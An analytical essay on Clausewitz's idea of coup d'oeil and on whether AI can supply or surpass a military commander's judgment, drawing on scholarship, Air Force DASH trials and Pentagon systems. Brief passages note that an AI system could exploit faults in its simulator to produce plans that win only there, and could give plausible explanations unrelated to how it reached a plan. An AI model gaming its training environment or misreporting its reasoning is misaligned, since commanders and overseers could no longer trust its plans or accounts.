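# Clausewitz's coup d'oeil and artificial intelligence in military command

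## What Clausewitz meant by coup d'oeil

In *On War*, Carl von Clausewitz used *coup d'oeil*, French for "glance", to mean a commander's ability to see quickly what a situation requires when most of the facts are missing. Clausewitz (1780–1831) was a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon. He wrote most of the book in the 1820s, according to The Strategy Bridge's *A Portrait of Carl von Clausewitz as a Senior Officer*, and died before he finished revising it. His widow Marie began publishing it in 1832. Western military schools still teach it, and officers and scholars now use its terms when they argue about artificial intelligence (AI) that drafts plans, advises commanders or acts without them.

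Ami-Jacques Rapin (2024), in *Clausewitzian Coup d’Oeil*, counts only three uses of the phrase in *On War*, all in Book 1, Chapter 3, which is about the genius for war. Much of the later argument is therefore based on a few paragraphs. Rapin thinks Clausewitz probably wrote the chapter after 1827.

### Danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance

Clausewitz uses "genius" to mean a very high mental capacity for a particular occupation. He describes military genius as a harmonious combination of powers of intellect and temperament, so courage without understanding is not enough. One power may predominate, but none may work against the rest.

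He derives these powers from the conditions of war. War is dangerous, so a soldier needs courage. Clausewitz distinguishes courage in the face of physical danger from courage to accept responsibility, whether to an outside authority or to one's own conscience. War also brings exertion and suffering, so a soldier needs physical and mental toughness, which may be innate or acquired. Clausewitz considers someone with these qualities and good sense a proper instrument of war, but not yet a commander.

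Clausewitz says that three-quarters of the things on which a commander must base action are hidden by uncertainty, and that finding the truth among them takes a fine and penetrating mind. An ordinary mind may find it once by accident, and unusual courage may make up for poor judgment on another occasion, but the average result over many cases will expose the deficiency. Clausewitz appeals to the average twice in the chapter, and he does not treat a single lucky success as genius. Chance adds to the uncertainty, because the commander keeps finding things different from what he expected. News also reaches him gradually, and each report may make him doubt his plan without giving him enough reason to abandon it, so he can become less sure as he learns more.

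Clausewitz writes that to come through this, a mind needs "some traces of inner light" that lead to the truth and the courage to follow that faint light. The light is coup d'oeil. In J. J. Graham's 1874 English translation, Clausewitz defines it as "the rapid discovery of a truth" that the ordinary mind either cannot see at all or sees only "after long examination and reflection". Rapin takes "truth" here to mean the right decision, and cites the strategic theorist Lukas Milevski's point that coup d'oeil includes finding the solution as well as understanding the situation. On this reading, a commander who correctly guessed where the enemy was but did not know how to respond would lack coup d'oeil.

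Determination (*Entschlossenheit*, which Graham translates as "resolution") is the courage to follow the light. Clausewitz says that intelligence alone does not produce it, since very clever people often lack it. It is an act of feeling, courage in the face of responsibility, that only the intellect can call up. The mind grasps that it must venture something, and the fear of wavering then drives out every other fear. In his view, people of little intelligence cannot show determination, because they act without reflection and so have no doubts to conquer. Nor does he use the term when someone already has sufficient grounds for acting. He also observes that officers who were resolute in junior posts often lose this quality on promotion, when they see the dangers of a wrong decision and everything around them is new.

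Presence of mind, which Clausewitz describes as a conquest over the unexpected, is closely related to coup d'oeil. A quick response to sudden danger need not be extraordinary, because its merit is that it came at once. The same idea might impress nobody after an hour's thought. Clausewitz later adds the staying power that he calls character. He advises a commander in doubtful cases to keep to his first opinion until a clear conviction forces him to change it. Obstinacy looks much the same from outside but comes from a mere dislike of contradiction, and Clausewitz admits that the two are often hard to tell apart in a concrete case.

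### From the eye to the mind's eye

The expression predates Clausewitz. *Shrewdness, coup d'œil, and genius* (Rapin, 2023) credits the French soldier and writer Jean-Charles de Folard with first making it a real concept. In 1724 Folard called coup d'oeil a gift from God that nobody could acquire, though those who had it could perfect it. He thought a slow gaze was dangerous because a general had to see the advantages and disadvantages of the battlefield immediately and act just as fast. In this sense, common in the eighteenth century, coup d'oeil mainly meant judging ground, distance and time. German writers called it *Augenmaß*, or measurement by eye.

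Clausewitz traces the narrow sense of coup d'oeil to early writers on war, who attended mostly to battles, where time and space mattered a great deal, especially when cavalry was the chief arm. But soldiers came to use the expression for any able decision in the moment of action, such as recognizing the right point to attack, so he concludes that it refers more often to the mental eye than to the physical one. He attributes the reading of terrain to a separate faculty, the sense of locality (*Ortssinn*), by which a person builds a mental map of an area from the parts in view.

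Scholars disagree about how much literal seeing remains in Clausewitz's idea of coup d'oeil. Antulio Echevarria and Christian Müller think the physical and the mental eye work together. Rapin thinks Clausewitz distinguished two meanings of the phrase and wanted to discard the visual one. The text favours Rapin, since Clausewitz talks of freeing the idea from what is too figurative and narrow in the expression. But Clausewitz's own usage was looser. In a history of the campaign of 1799, he quoted a letter in which the Russian commander Suvorov used *Augenmaß*, and added in brackets "namely coup d'oeil".

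Clausewitz's larger change was to extend coup d'oeil from tactics to strategy. Tactics, for him, is the use of forces in a battle, and strategy is the use of battles for the purpose of the war. He grants that coup d'oeil belongs more to tactics, but strategy also sometimes requires rapid decisions, so it needs coup d'oeil too. At the top of an army, the conduct of war and the policy of the state coincide, and the general becomes a statesman. He has to take in all the relations of the state while knowing exactly what he can do with the means he has. Clausewitz withholds the title of genius from Charles XII of Sweden, a formidable soldier, because Charles could not subordinate his use of force to a higher judgment. Decisions at this level involve so many factors, most of which can only be estimated as probabilities, that Clausewitz agrees with Bonaparte's remark that the problems would be worthy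 of Newton or Euler. The general cannot work them out on paper, and without an intuitive perception of the truth he would be overwhelmed by the number of considerations.

### Tact of judgment, and whether talent can be learned

Four chapters later, in discussing friction, Clausewitz describes a more ordinary kind of judgment. Friction is the mass of petty difficulties that separates real war from war on paper. Fog keeps a report from reaching the general, for example, or rain turns a three-hour march into one of eight. Clausewitz writes, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." Officers cannot learn friction from theory. Experience of it gives them what he calls tact of judgment (*Takt des Urteils*), which he compares to the ease of a man of the world who, from long habit, speaks and moves as the occasion demands. An officer with this tact recognizes without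 deliberation that something will not do. Clausewitz adds that tact is most important when handling countless small and varied matters, and less so in great decisive cases, where a commander can consult other people.

Rapin treats tact of judgment as an ordinary intuition, which most generals use with varying success, and coup d'oeil as its extraordinary form, found in the few who always judge correctly. He takes the contrast from a late note by Clausewitz on his unfinished manuscript, which separates the great generals from the rest in this way. Clausewitz uses the terms less consistently elsewhere. In the chapter on genius he asks for "the tact of its judgment" to deal with the same uncertainty that coup d'oeil is supposed to see through, and in a passage on boldness he names genius and tact of judgment together as though they were the same. Rapin acknowledges the passage on boldness but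 prefers the late note as more coherent. His distinction is a reconstruction, but it fits Clausewitz's definition of coup d'oeil, which expressly excludes the ordinary mind.

Clausewitz says plainly that practice improves tact of judgment, but he never says outright whether coup d'oeil is innate or acquired. Rapin infers that practice can bring an ordinary general closer to the genius's coup d'oeil but never all the way. Passages in Book 2 support both views. Clausewitz argues that most of the ideas in anyone's head are acquired, and he calls it an exaggeration to treat the conduct of war as a purely natural function, though he thinks people who do so are closer to the truth than those who prize false knowledge. Yet he also thinks that high command takes a special talent, an "intellectual instinct" that draws the essence out of experience as bees draw honey from flowers. This suggests that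 the knowledge is learned and the faculty that uses it is more like a gift, though he does not settle how much practice can improve that faculty.

### Coup d'oeil as expertise

Modern military educators have a practical reason to want a firmer answer, since an army can only train what people can learn. Trent Lythgoe, writing in the US Army's journal *Military Review* in 2023, treats coup d'oeil as "adaptive tactical expertise". Adam Biggs, a US Navy officer with a doctorate in cognitive psychology, takes up the idea in *Approaching the Military as a Profession Through the Clausewitzian Trinity* (2026). He explains that routine expertise applies knowledge to common and predictable situations, while adaptive expertise still works when conditions are unpredictable. He draws a comparison with chess, where a novice needs a long look to memorise a position but a grandmaster can reconstruct it after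 a glance, because familiarity makes perception easier and lets the player take in more at once. Biggs recommends short tactical decision games, each designed to exercise a particular skill such as sizing up a situation quickly, and premortems, in which officers imagine that their plan has failed and try to explain why.

This is sensible as a training programme but weaker as a reading of Clausewitz. Biggs more or less concedes this by offering it as an alternative interpretation that suits junior officers better than talk of inborn genius. A chess player can see the whole board, whereas Clausewitz's commander cannot see three-quarters of what he needs. Rapin complains that accounts like Lythgoe's return to the tactical coup d'oeil of the eighteenth century and drop the strategic and political level at which Clausewitz placed the idea. Rapin does accept that these accounts are coherent on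 their own terms, as attempts to develop intuition in officers of every rank.

In a 2005 monograph on Army planning, William Duggan of Columbia Business School proposed "strategic intuition" as a way to reconcile analytical and intuitive methods of decision, and likened it to coup d'oeil. He distinguishes it from expert intuition, which is fast judgment based on patterns learned through long practice and works in familiar situations. Strategic intuition works in new situations by recombining elements from history and other people's experience, which a flash of insight joins into a course of action. Duggan finds four steps of this process in Clausewitz: examples from history, presence of mind, the flash itself, and resolution.

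The last three are certainly in the chapter on genius. Examples from history are not, and Rapin objects that Duggan has imported them from a different chapter, in which Clausewitz discusses how theorists should use historical cases. Clausewitz never makes coup d'oeil depend on historical examples. Duggan also calls strategic intuition "always slow", which is hard to reconcile with a definition whose first requirement is rapidity. He could reply that the flash comes suddenly however long the mind has been preparing for it, but a commander in Clausewitz's chapter often has no time to wait for it. Duggan's claim that familiarity cannot fully explain coup d'oeil survives these objections, and Rapin agrees that coup d'oeil is more than expert intuition.

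### When the enemy withdraws his batteries

An example from Book 2 shows where a learned pattern is no longer enough. In one of Clausewitz's senses of the word, a rule lets a person infer a hidden truth from a visible sign. Unusual cooking in the enemy's camp, for instance, suggests that he is about to move. When the enemy begins to limber up his artillery, hitching the guns to be hauled away, the rule is to attack with renewed vigour. Removing the guns implies that he means to give up the fight and is therefore starting to withdraw his troops. While he withdraws, he can neither make a serious stand nor retreat gradually and in good order.

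Each step usually holds but can fail. The battery may only be changing position, or the enemy may want to lure his opponent forward. Clausewitz's tactical principles also include sparing one's forces as much as possible for the final struggle, and an exhausted division may break that principle by obeying the rule about the guns. But a good tactician could settle these doubts by looking harder at the battlefield.

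Rapin points out that a general may also let the enemy go for a different kind of reason, because real wars do not always aim to destroy the opposing army. Suppose the general's government is close to a settlement and needs the enemy's ruler to stay strong enough at home to sign it. Even if the guns really are leaving, the enemy is retreating and an attack would succeed, attacking would be a mistake, and the general could not tell this from anything visible on the field.

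Clausewitz thought rules and methods had their uses. Repeated drill makes troops quick and precise and reduces friction, and junior officers need set procedures because there are many of them and their ability varies. But method has less use at higher ranks. He compares tactics to mowing a field, where nobody considers the single stalk, and the great decisions of a war to felling large trees, where the axe must suit the lean of each trunk. He calls plans for whole campaigns delivered "all ready made as if from a machine" worthless. His example is the Prussian army of 1806, whose generals destroyed their own force around Jena by attacking in the oblique order that had won battles for Frederick the Great, even though the conditions that had made it work no longer existed.

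### Why theory cannot stand in for judgment

Clausewitz thinks a complete theory of war is impossible, however many rules and exceptions it includes. The quantities in war are uncertain, many of them are moral (courage, fear, the temper of the troops), and the enemy reacts to whatever one does. Theory can deal with classes of cases, but it must leave the individual case to judgment and talent. He writes that it should educate the mind of the future commander "but not accompany him to the field of battle", much as a good tutor does not lead a pupil by the hand for life.

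Clausewitz's second reason is that a commander must carry all his knowledge within himself. An architect who works out the strength of a pier can apply a formula he did not discover and accept a result that is, in a sense, external to him. A commander's situation changes too fast for that, so he must be able to decide at any moment from his own knowledge.

The historian Jon Sumida, in *Decoding Clausewitz* (2008), observed that Clausewitz directs his analysis at the commander-in-chief, and that the idea of coup d'oeil allows him to cope with the problem of uncertainty. Rapin builds on this, arguing that if some people can find their way through the uncertainty of war, theory can study how they do it and help generals who will never be geniuses to judge better. Sumida and another historian, Clifford Rogers, have disputed whether genius may rise above the rules. Rapin thinks their dispute is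 largely about what counts as a "rule", because Rogers's examples are general propositions about war that are close to self-evident, whereas the instruction about the enemy's guns is the kind of rule a commander can rightly set aside.

Discussing machines in command today requires a few terms that Clausewitz did not have. A course of action is a plan that a staff prepares for a commander to choose, change or reject. Decision support is software that provides information or recommendations to the person who decides. A system is autonomous when it selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one.

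Clausewitz's account suggests three things that someone might ask a machine to supply. The most modest is a good tactical plan, such as when and where to strike the army that is hauling off its guns. Strategic insight is more demanding because it also requires understanding the political purpose, which may make the strike a mistake. The third is the resolve to act, which Clausewitz attributed to feeling and the burden of responsibility, and which he thought the cleverest people could lack entirely.

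## The case that machines can supply or surpass a commander's judgment

Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made a modest version of this case to Breaking Defense in January 2021. He said the insight Clausewitz called coup d'oeil comes from understanding one's own capabilities and the enemy's, and from being able to simulate mentally what will follow a move left or right. Groen said AI could do all of that for a commander. It would not turn everybody into a Napoleon, he said, but combat was becoming so fast that a commander without such help would always be behind.

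Napoleon could survey a battle from high ground and send off an aide with orders. Later battles were too large to see from any hill, so armies built large staffs to collect reports and brief the commander, a cycle that can take hours or days. Groen wanted AI to take over the watching and tallying. Breaking Defense called the result a "virtual hilltop", from which one person could again see the whole battle at a glance. That sounds more like the eighteenth-century coup d'oeil than Clausewitz's, because a display can show only what sensors have picked up. Groen's point about simulation is stronger, because playing moves forward is part of judging them, and a computer can play out far more than a person can. But it needs a decent model of the enemy, and someone has to tell it which outcomes are worth having.

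### Firefighters, clinicians and generals

Gerras and Hill (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, went much further in *Meat Versus Machines*, published that September in the college's online journal. American policy keeps a human in control of lethal decisions partly on the assumption that no machine can match human intuition. Gerras and Hill think this assumption is dangerous and that its defenders mean at least three different things by "intuition".

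Metaphysical intuition is access to truth from a spiritual source. Folard's gift from God would belong here. Gerras and Hill set it aside because no experiment could persuade a believer to give it up. Evolutionary intuition is the gut feelings and mental shortcuts that humans inherited from their ancestors' struggle to survive. These are fast but biased, and Gerras and Hill point to the many commanders who trusted their instincts against the evidence and met disaster. They reject the argument that a machine cannot compete here because it did not evolve as humans did. In their view, this confuses ways with ends, since a machine has to reach good decisions but need not reach them as humans do.

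Expert intuition is the remaining candidate, the serious one and the closest to Clausewitz's tact of judgment. The psychologist Gary Klein studied it in firefighters, nurses, pilots and soldiers. An experienced firefighter arriving at a fire recalls a similar one, then checks more closely whether the action that worked there suits the current fire. If it doesn't, the firefighter considers other actions one at a time. The process is quick and largely automatic, and the best experts are very good at it.

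Gerras and Hill counter Klein with the work of another psychologist, Paul Meehl, who compared the predictions of clinicians and other professionals with those of statistical methods. The methods were often crude, but they consistently did as well as the experts or better. Experts tend to be overconfident and to be swayed by irrelevant facts. They also contradict themselves when they see the same data twice, while a formula gives the same answer each time.

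Daniel Kahneman argued that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain patterns worth learning, the expert has practiced in it repeatedly, and feedback is prompt and clear. Firefighting comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. War seldom does, because circumstances change, feedback is late or ambiguous, and a bad decision may kill the person who would have learned from it. Gerras and Hill conclude that expert intuition for war is almost impossible to develop outside long conflicts and difficult to develop even during them.

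Few generals fight enough campaigns for their average result to mean much, so an army may mistake a lucky officer for a genius. This is a problem for Clausewitz, who relied on the average result over many cases to expose a commander without real ability.

But Kahneman's conditions also limit machines. A statistical formula built from many past cases with recorded outcomes can beat a clinician because it detects weak cues that people miss or apply inconsistently. It can't do this where the cues carry no information, or where those of the last war no longer hold in the next. Nobody has records of several hundred comparable campaigns showing what each commander knew at the time and how each decision turned out. Gerras and Hill's argument against the general's intuition therefore also applies to much of the training a machine would need to replace it.

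They reply that AI no longer needs masses of data, because newer systems can perform a task after seeing a few examples of it or none. Newer systems can do this, but only by drawing on an enormous body of earlier training, which may not carry over to war. Their second reply is stronger. A machine can survive its mistakes and learn from them, while an officer may be killed by his. It could lose a simulated battle a million times and learn from each loss.

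This kind of learning, in which a program plays against itself, has worked very well in chess and Go. The rules of those games are known exactly, and the program can always tell who won. A war simulator has to include things that nobody can specify as exactly, such as how an exhausted battalion behaves or how much loss a government will accept. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, warn that simulations built on bad data will lead to the wrong conclusions. A system could also learn to exploit faults in its simulator and produce plans that win only there. Human officers have a similar problem with exercises, and Gerras and Hill admit that training is not war itself.

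The Pentagon is trying to narrow this gap. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told a congressional subcommittee in May 2026 about Ender's Foundry, a simulation environment for developing new tactics that takes in data from live exercises. Live exercises can supply realistic figures for how long units take to move or how often their radios fail, but not an enemy who is really trying to win. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) gives no results from the project.

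Gerras and Hill show that human superiority can't be assumed, but not that machines are superior. They more or less agree, since they ask researchers to treat the human advantage as a theory to test. Yet they also call it inevitable that machines will make lethal and other high-stakes decisions, a claim that needs a further argument about speed. A podcast in which they discussed the series, released in December 2024, is summed up on its page in one line: "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose" (War Room, 2024). When missiles are already in the air, a mediocre decision made in a second can beat an excellent one made in an hour. The argument is weaker for choosing a campaign, where Clausewitz thought only some decisions had to be quick.

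### Plans that nobody understands

If a machine did become the better strategist, its best plans might look like mistakes. Hill and Blair (2025) start from this possibility in *Alien Oracles*. Hill is the Andrew Hill cited earlier, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer at US Army Cyber Command. Their historical example is Ulysses S. Grant's campaign against the Confederate city of Vicksburg in 1863. Grant proposed to cut loose from his supply depots, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought this reckless and predicted defeat, but did his part, and Vicksburg fell. Their modern example is a 2016 match between AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind laboratory, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go masters at first dismissed the program's 37th move in one game as an error, but it turned out to be pivotal.

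Hill and Blair argue that a system that learns by playing against itself is free of human habits, so the more original its plan, the less a commander will understand it. Asking the system to explain the plan may not help, because it can give a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached the plan. The commander must then either act on a plan he does not understand or reject it and risk losing to an enemy willing to act on such plans. Hill and Blair quote a suggestion that the new coup d'oeil will be an intuition about when to trust a model and when to question it, but they doubt that anyone could have such an intuition about a plan far enough beyond human understanding.

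Neither example quite fits. Sherman understood Grant's plan but disagreed about the risk, and Grant could have defended it in terms any officer would recognize. Vicksburg also became famous because it worked. AlphaGo's move really was puzzling, but the game had a definite winner, and anyone can replay it as often as they like. Wilcox and Metcalf dispute the idea of commanders serving as agents of a machine they cannot understand. In experiments at the Army War College, language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember over long stretches. That objection will not last, because it rests on models from 2025 or earlier, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves say the technology has already moved on.

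Since explanation fails, Hill and Blair would base trust on checking, as field artillery does. A battery fires only when independent calculations of the firing data match within a tolerance. Similarly, several AI systems with different algorithms or training data would work on the same problem, and a plan they agreed on would go to the commander. Gunners also expect the first shot to miss and correct their aim by observing where it lands. In the same way, people would treat disagreement among the systems as a sign of bias or bad data that needs attention.

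Grant's plan would probably not pass the test of agreement. If five systems planned the Vicksburg campaign, four might recommend keeping the supply line and only one abandoning it. Hill and Blair would say that the odd plan has not been rejected, since the disagreement prompts a human to investigate. But that human is in Sherman's position, facing a plan that contradicts his training and an explanation he has been told not to trust, and he will probably choose the orthodox course. If all five systems converged on the strange plan, he would have a much better reason to adopt it, provided that they were independent. Systems trained on the same histories or in similar simulators could share an error. The comparison with gunnery is also weaker than it looks, because a firing calculation has one right answer and a campaign may have several good plans.

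A better check would have the other systems try to defeat the unusual plan, rather than test whether they would have proposed it. A chess program that overlooked a brilliant sacrifice can often confirm that it works once given the move. Hill and Blair come close to this when they write of recommendations surviving adversarial scrutiny, though the test they describe compares the systems' answers. Trying to defeat the plan would preserve more originality, but it would again depend on a good simulator. Sherman finally went along with Grant because he knew and trusted him, and a machine would need its own record to be trusted in that way.

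### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has begun to compile one for much smaller decisions. In 2025 it held three two-week trials in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software companies built planning tools during the trials, and battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, worked through simulated problems with and without the tools.

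The DASH-2 trial, in July 2025, involved choosing a weapon for a given target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who took part in running the trials, said the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which is the kind of error that is easy to miss.

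Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the trials, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the software made errors at about the same rate as people. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. That is far more than anyone could check, so how well a tool ranks its options matters more than how many it produces.

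DASH-3 took place that September and produced the figures that people now quote. Six companies and one military team built tools to generate whole courses of action for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the tools took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

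The gap is large, but it compares the best of several tools with human performance in general. Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems that spanned several services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the people and the machines received about 20 pages of briefing documents, parts of which the people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the 97% score had put its data into a consistent format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Human controllers also had to add the weather by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had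 closed.

These conditions favoured the machines, but some were fair. A war across several services would also push officers outside their specialties, and a commander who cannot keep the relevant facts in mind has the problem Clausewitz described. The data preparation is a more serious limitation, because in war no vendor cleans the reports before they arrive, and some are false.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither it nor Henley identifies the raters, says whether they knew which plans came from machines, or gives the number of plans. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) take "viable" to mean roughly that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the available forces. A plan can meet that standard and still need work, which may be why one operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen,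 described some of the output as "80% solutions". The raters also seem to have judged the plans as proposals, without playing them out against an opponent, since neither Breaking Defense nor Henley describes an enemy who adapted to them.

The trials in 2026 were more demanding, but the Air Force has published less about their accuracy. In May it linked three kinds of tool: one identified possible actions against a target, another matched weapons to those actions, and a third built the full plan. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose crew completed five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. The airmen and Space Force members who used the tools also acted as "expert evaluators", giving feedback to developers who sat directly behind them. That helps developers improve the software, but it is a poor way to get an independent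 assessment. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results, above all in speed.

In the July 2026 scenarios, the rules of engagement changed while the operators were working. Ohlund said that this round focused on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, and that the trials were moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios". The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for the quality of the plans. The obvious next test is against an opponent who reacts, and a score from that test would be much stronger evidence than the 97%.

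### What commanders already use

Ohlund said after the DASH-3 trial that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. But the American military already uses other AI in combat, mainly Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence on a digital map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations, in which a user picks a target that the software has detected, compares ways of striking it by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike. Stanley told Congress that Maven had more than 50,000 users. He said Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks during Operation Epic Fury, a campaign that drew retaliatory strikes from Iran.

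Stanley considered it settled that such systems work. His figures show that the systems can greatly increase the number of strikes, but not how many of the targets were worth striking or whether the strikes served the purpose of the war.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". This is nearly what Groen had described five years earlier. The announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. It promises testing and oversight but reports no results.

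The evidence is fairly strong that machines can produce a good tactical plan quickly when people have prepared the data, and they may do it better than officers working under pressure on unfamiliar problems. The trials did not test strategic insight, because nobody in them had to ask whether an attack served the war's political purpose. By the standard that Richards and Arrington describe, a plan to attack the retreating army would count as viable if the forces were available and had enough fuel, even if the general's government was about to settle with the enemy's ruler, as in the earlier example.

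Richards and Arrington propose a similar division in practice. They would use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, and keep largely intact the part that coordinates it and answers for the result. They also want the Pentagon to try this in one headquarters first, because a small staff may not cope if it loses its network or a section chief during a crisis.

None of these systems supplies the resolve to act. The pressure that rattled the operators in DASH-3 did not affect the software, but that is not determination in Clausewitz's sense, because the software had no doubts to overcome. The Pentagon leaves the decision, and the responsibility for it, with the commander. If a crew can now prepare five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one, the commander will have several times as many decisions to answer for.

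## The case that a commander's judgment is beyond machines

In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that AI will not make command decisions at any level of war, or be of much use to those who do. Cameron Hunter worked on nuclear politics and Bleddyn Bowen on strategic theory, both at the University of Leicester. Better results in harder trials would not persuade them, because their objection is about logic. They argue that war demands one kind of inference and machine learning carries out another, so more data and computing power will not remove the mismatch.

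### Guessing at an explanation

Induction uses past cases to form an expectation about the next one. Abduction uses incomplete or surprising evidence to form a hypothesis that would explain it. C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs strategic research at the US Army War College, gives an example in *Fighting with Data* (2026) that helps show the difference.

Sensors detect a group of enemy armoured vehicles in a valley. If vehicles spaced in a certain way have usually been preparing to defend, an officer who sees that spacing again and expects a defence is using induction. But these vehicles are too far apart for a defence and too irregularly placed for an attack. The soldiers watching them use abduction when they guess that the formation is a feint, or that the vehicles are protecting something valuable, such as air defences or long-range weapons. Either guess would explain the odd spacing, but either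 may be wrong, so the soldiers look for radio signals or supply vehicles that would favour one over the other.

Clausewitz's commander, with three-quarters of the facts hidden, has to rely heavily on abduction, which means inferring the most likely explanation from incomplete evidence. So did Wellington, who described the business of war as "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". Wilcox and Metcalf quote the remark to define command as deduction, which means drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Abduction fits the remark better, since Wellington could reason correctly and still guess wrong.

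### The argument from logic

Hunter and Bowen say Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI* first inspired their article. Their first premise is that command decisions call for abduction. The second is that machine learning is inductive, because it finds regularities in examples and projects them onto new cases. It therefore faces the problem of induction, which is that no run of past cases guarantees the next. The third premise is that neither form of logic can replace the other. A record of ten thousand ordinary formations shows that the one in the valley is odd, but does not explain it. If all three premises hold, more records would improve a machine's ability to detect the oddity but not to identify its cause.

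Optimists about AI often cite programs that win at chess and Go. Two earlier sceptics, Adam Aycock and William Glenney, replied that the game AlphaGo plays is neither warfare nor strategy, though they seemed to allow AI some tactical sense. Hunter and Bowen agree with this reply but think it is not pessimistic enough, because the pair did not examine the logic of machine decisions.

In this argument, the biggest hurdle for machines is undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The argument draws on a proof about the card game Magic: The Gathering. Players could in principle set up a game that works as a computer, and no algorithm can always tell how such a game will end. The argument is that war is messier than any card game, so it should be even further beyond calculation. But undecidability only rules out a method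 that never fails, and nobody needs one. People play Magic well without being able to settle every possible position, and there is no proof that generals escape the same limit.

The first premise is mostly sound. Wilcox and Metcalf support it with Lawrence Freedman's history of command since the Korean War, in which they say he found no meaningful pattern. But if there is no pattern, officers don't learn much from studying old campaigns either. Some of command is also routine. Inferring from unusual cooking that a march is imminent, as in Clausewitz's example, only requires recognizing a familiar sign, and in the DASH-3 trial nearly all of the best tool's plans were viable. Hunter and Bowen's claim that AI has little use in tactical command is less convincing now, at least where people prepare the data.

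### What training rules out

The second premise rests on a confusion between how a system learns and what it can do afterwards. It is fair to call the training of a language model inductive, because training adjusts the model until it predicts its examples well. But a medical student also learns from cases and is not restricted to counting them. When a patient's symptoms match none of those cases, the student can still suggest a disease that would account for all the symptoms.

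Mathematics gives a cleaner test. If learning by induction left a system capable only of induction, it could not do deduction either, yet by late 2026 AI systems had settled conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In November OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), counts this among the two big open problems in optimization. The proof-checking program Lean confirmed the result. The system had no published disproof to copy, because the question was still open. It had to come up with something new and then show by deduction that it worked, though this isn't quite abduction, because the system was not explaining a piece of evidence.

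Hunter and Bowen described machine learning as "narrow AI" and said general AI existed only in science fiction. It is hard to call a model narrow when it can write code, draft a campaign plan and prove a theorem. They could correctly answer that such a model is still machine learning, but they would then have to explain how machine learning can prove a theorem.

Pfaff takes nearly the opposite view, that AI is particularly valuable in supporting abduction. His example is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the soldiers think of the feint and the hidden air defences, while the model only flags the vehicles as unusual and later searches intelligence reports for a precedent. Pfaff does list generating candidate explanations among the tasks that machines will take over, and a current language model could easily suggest a feint. But a commander needs to know how often the model's top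 explanation would be right, and an argument about logic can't settle that.

### Problems nobody can check

Defenders of human judgment have a better reply, that mathematics is the easy case. A system working on a conjecture can make thousands of bad guesses, because it can check each one and stop at the first that works. Command is among the most open-ended kinds of work. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, yet in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

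In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) makes a similar point using the distinction between puzzles and mysteries drawn by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data and processing power can often improve an attempt at it, whereas a mystery has no objectively correct solution. Whether a blurred shape is a tank is a puzzle, since someone can in principle go and look, but what the enemy intends to do next month is a mystery. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, because a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have relied on a coincidence in the data.

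The enemy also reacts. During the Vietnam War, American forces used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos, hoping to find North Vietnamese supplies. According to an account published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the project was expensive and mildly successful at best, and the enemy easily spoofed it. Hunter and Bowen cite a more recent case. In 2023, seven years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a human player beat a leading Go program by exploiting a blind spot. But another computer program had found that blind spot, so the opponent most likely to fool a military AI may be another AI.

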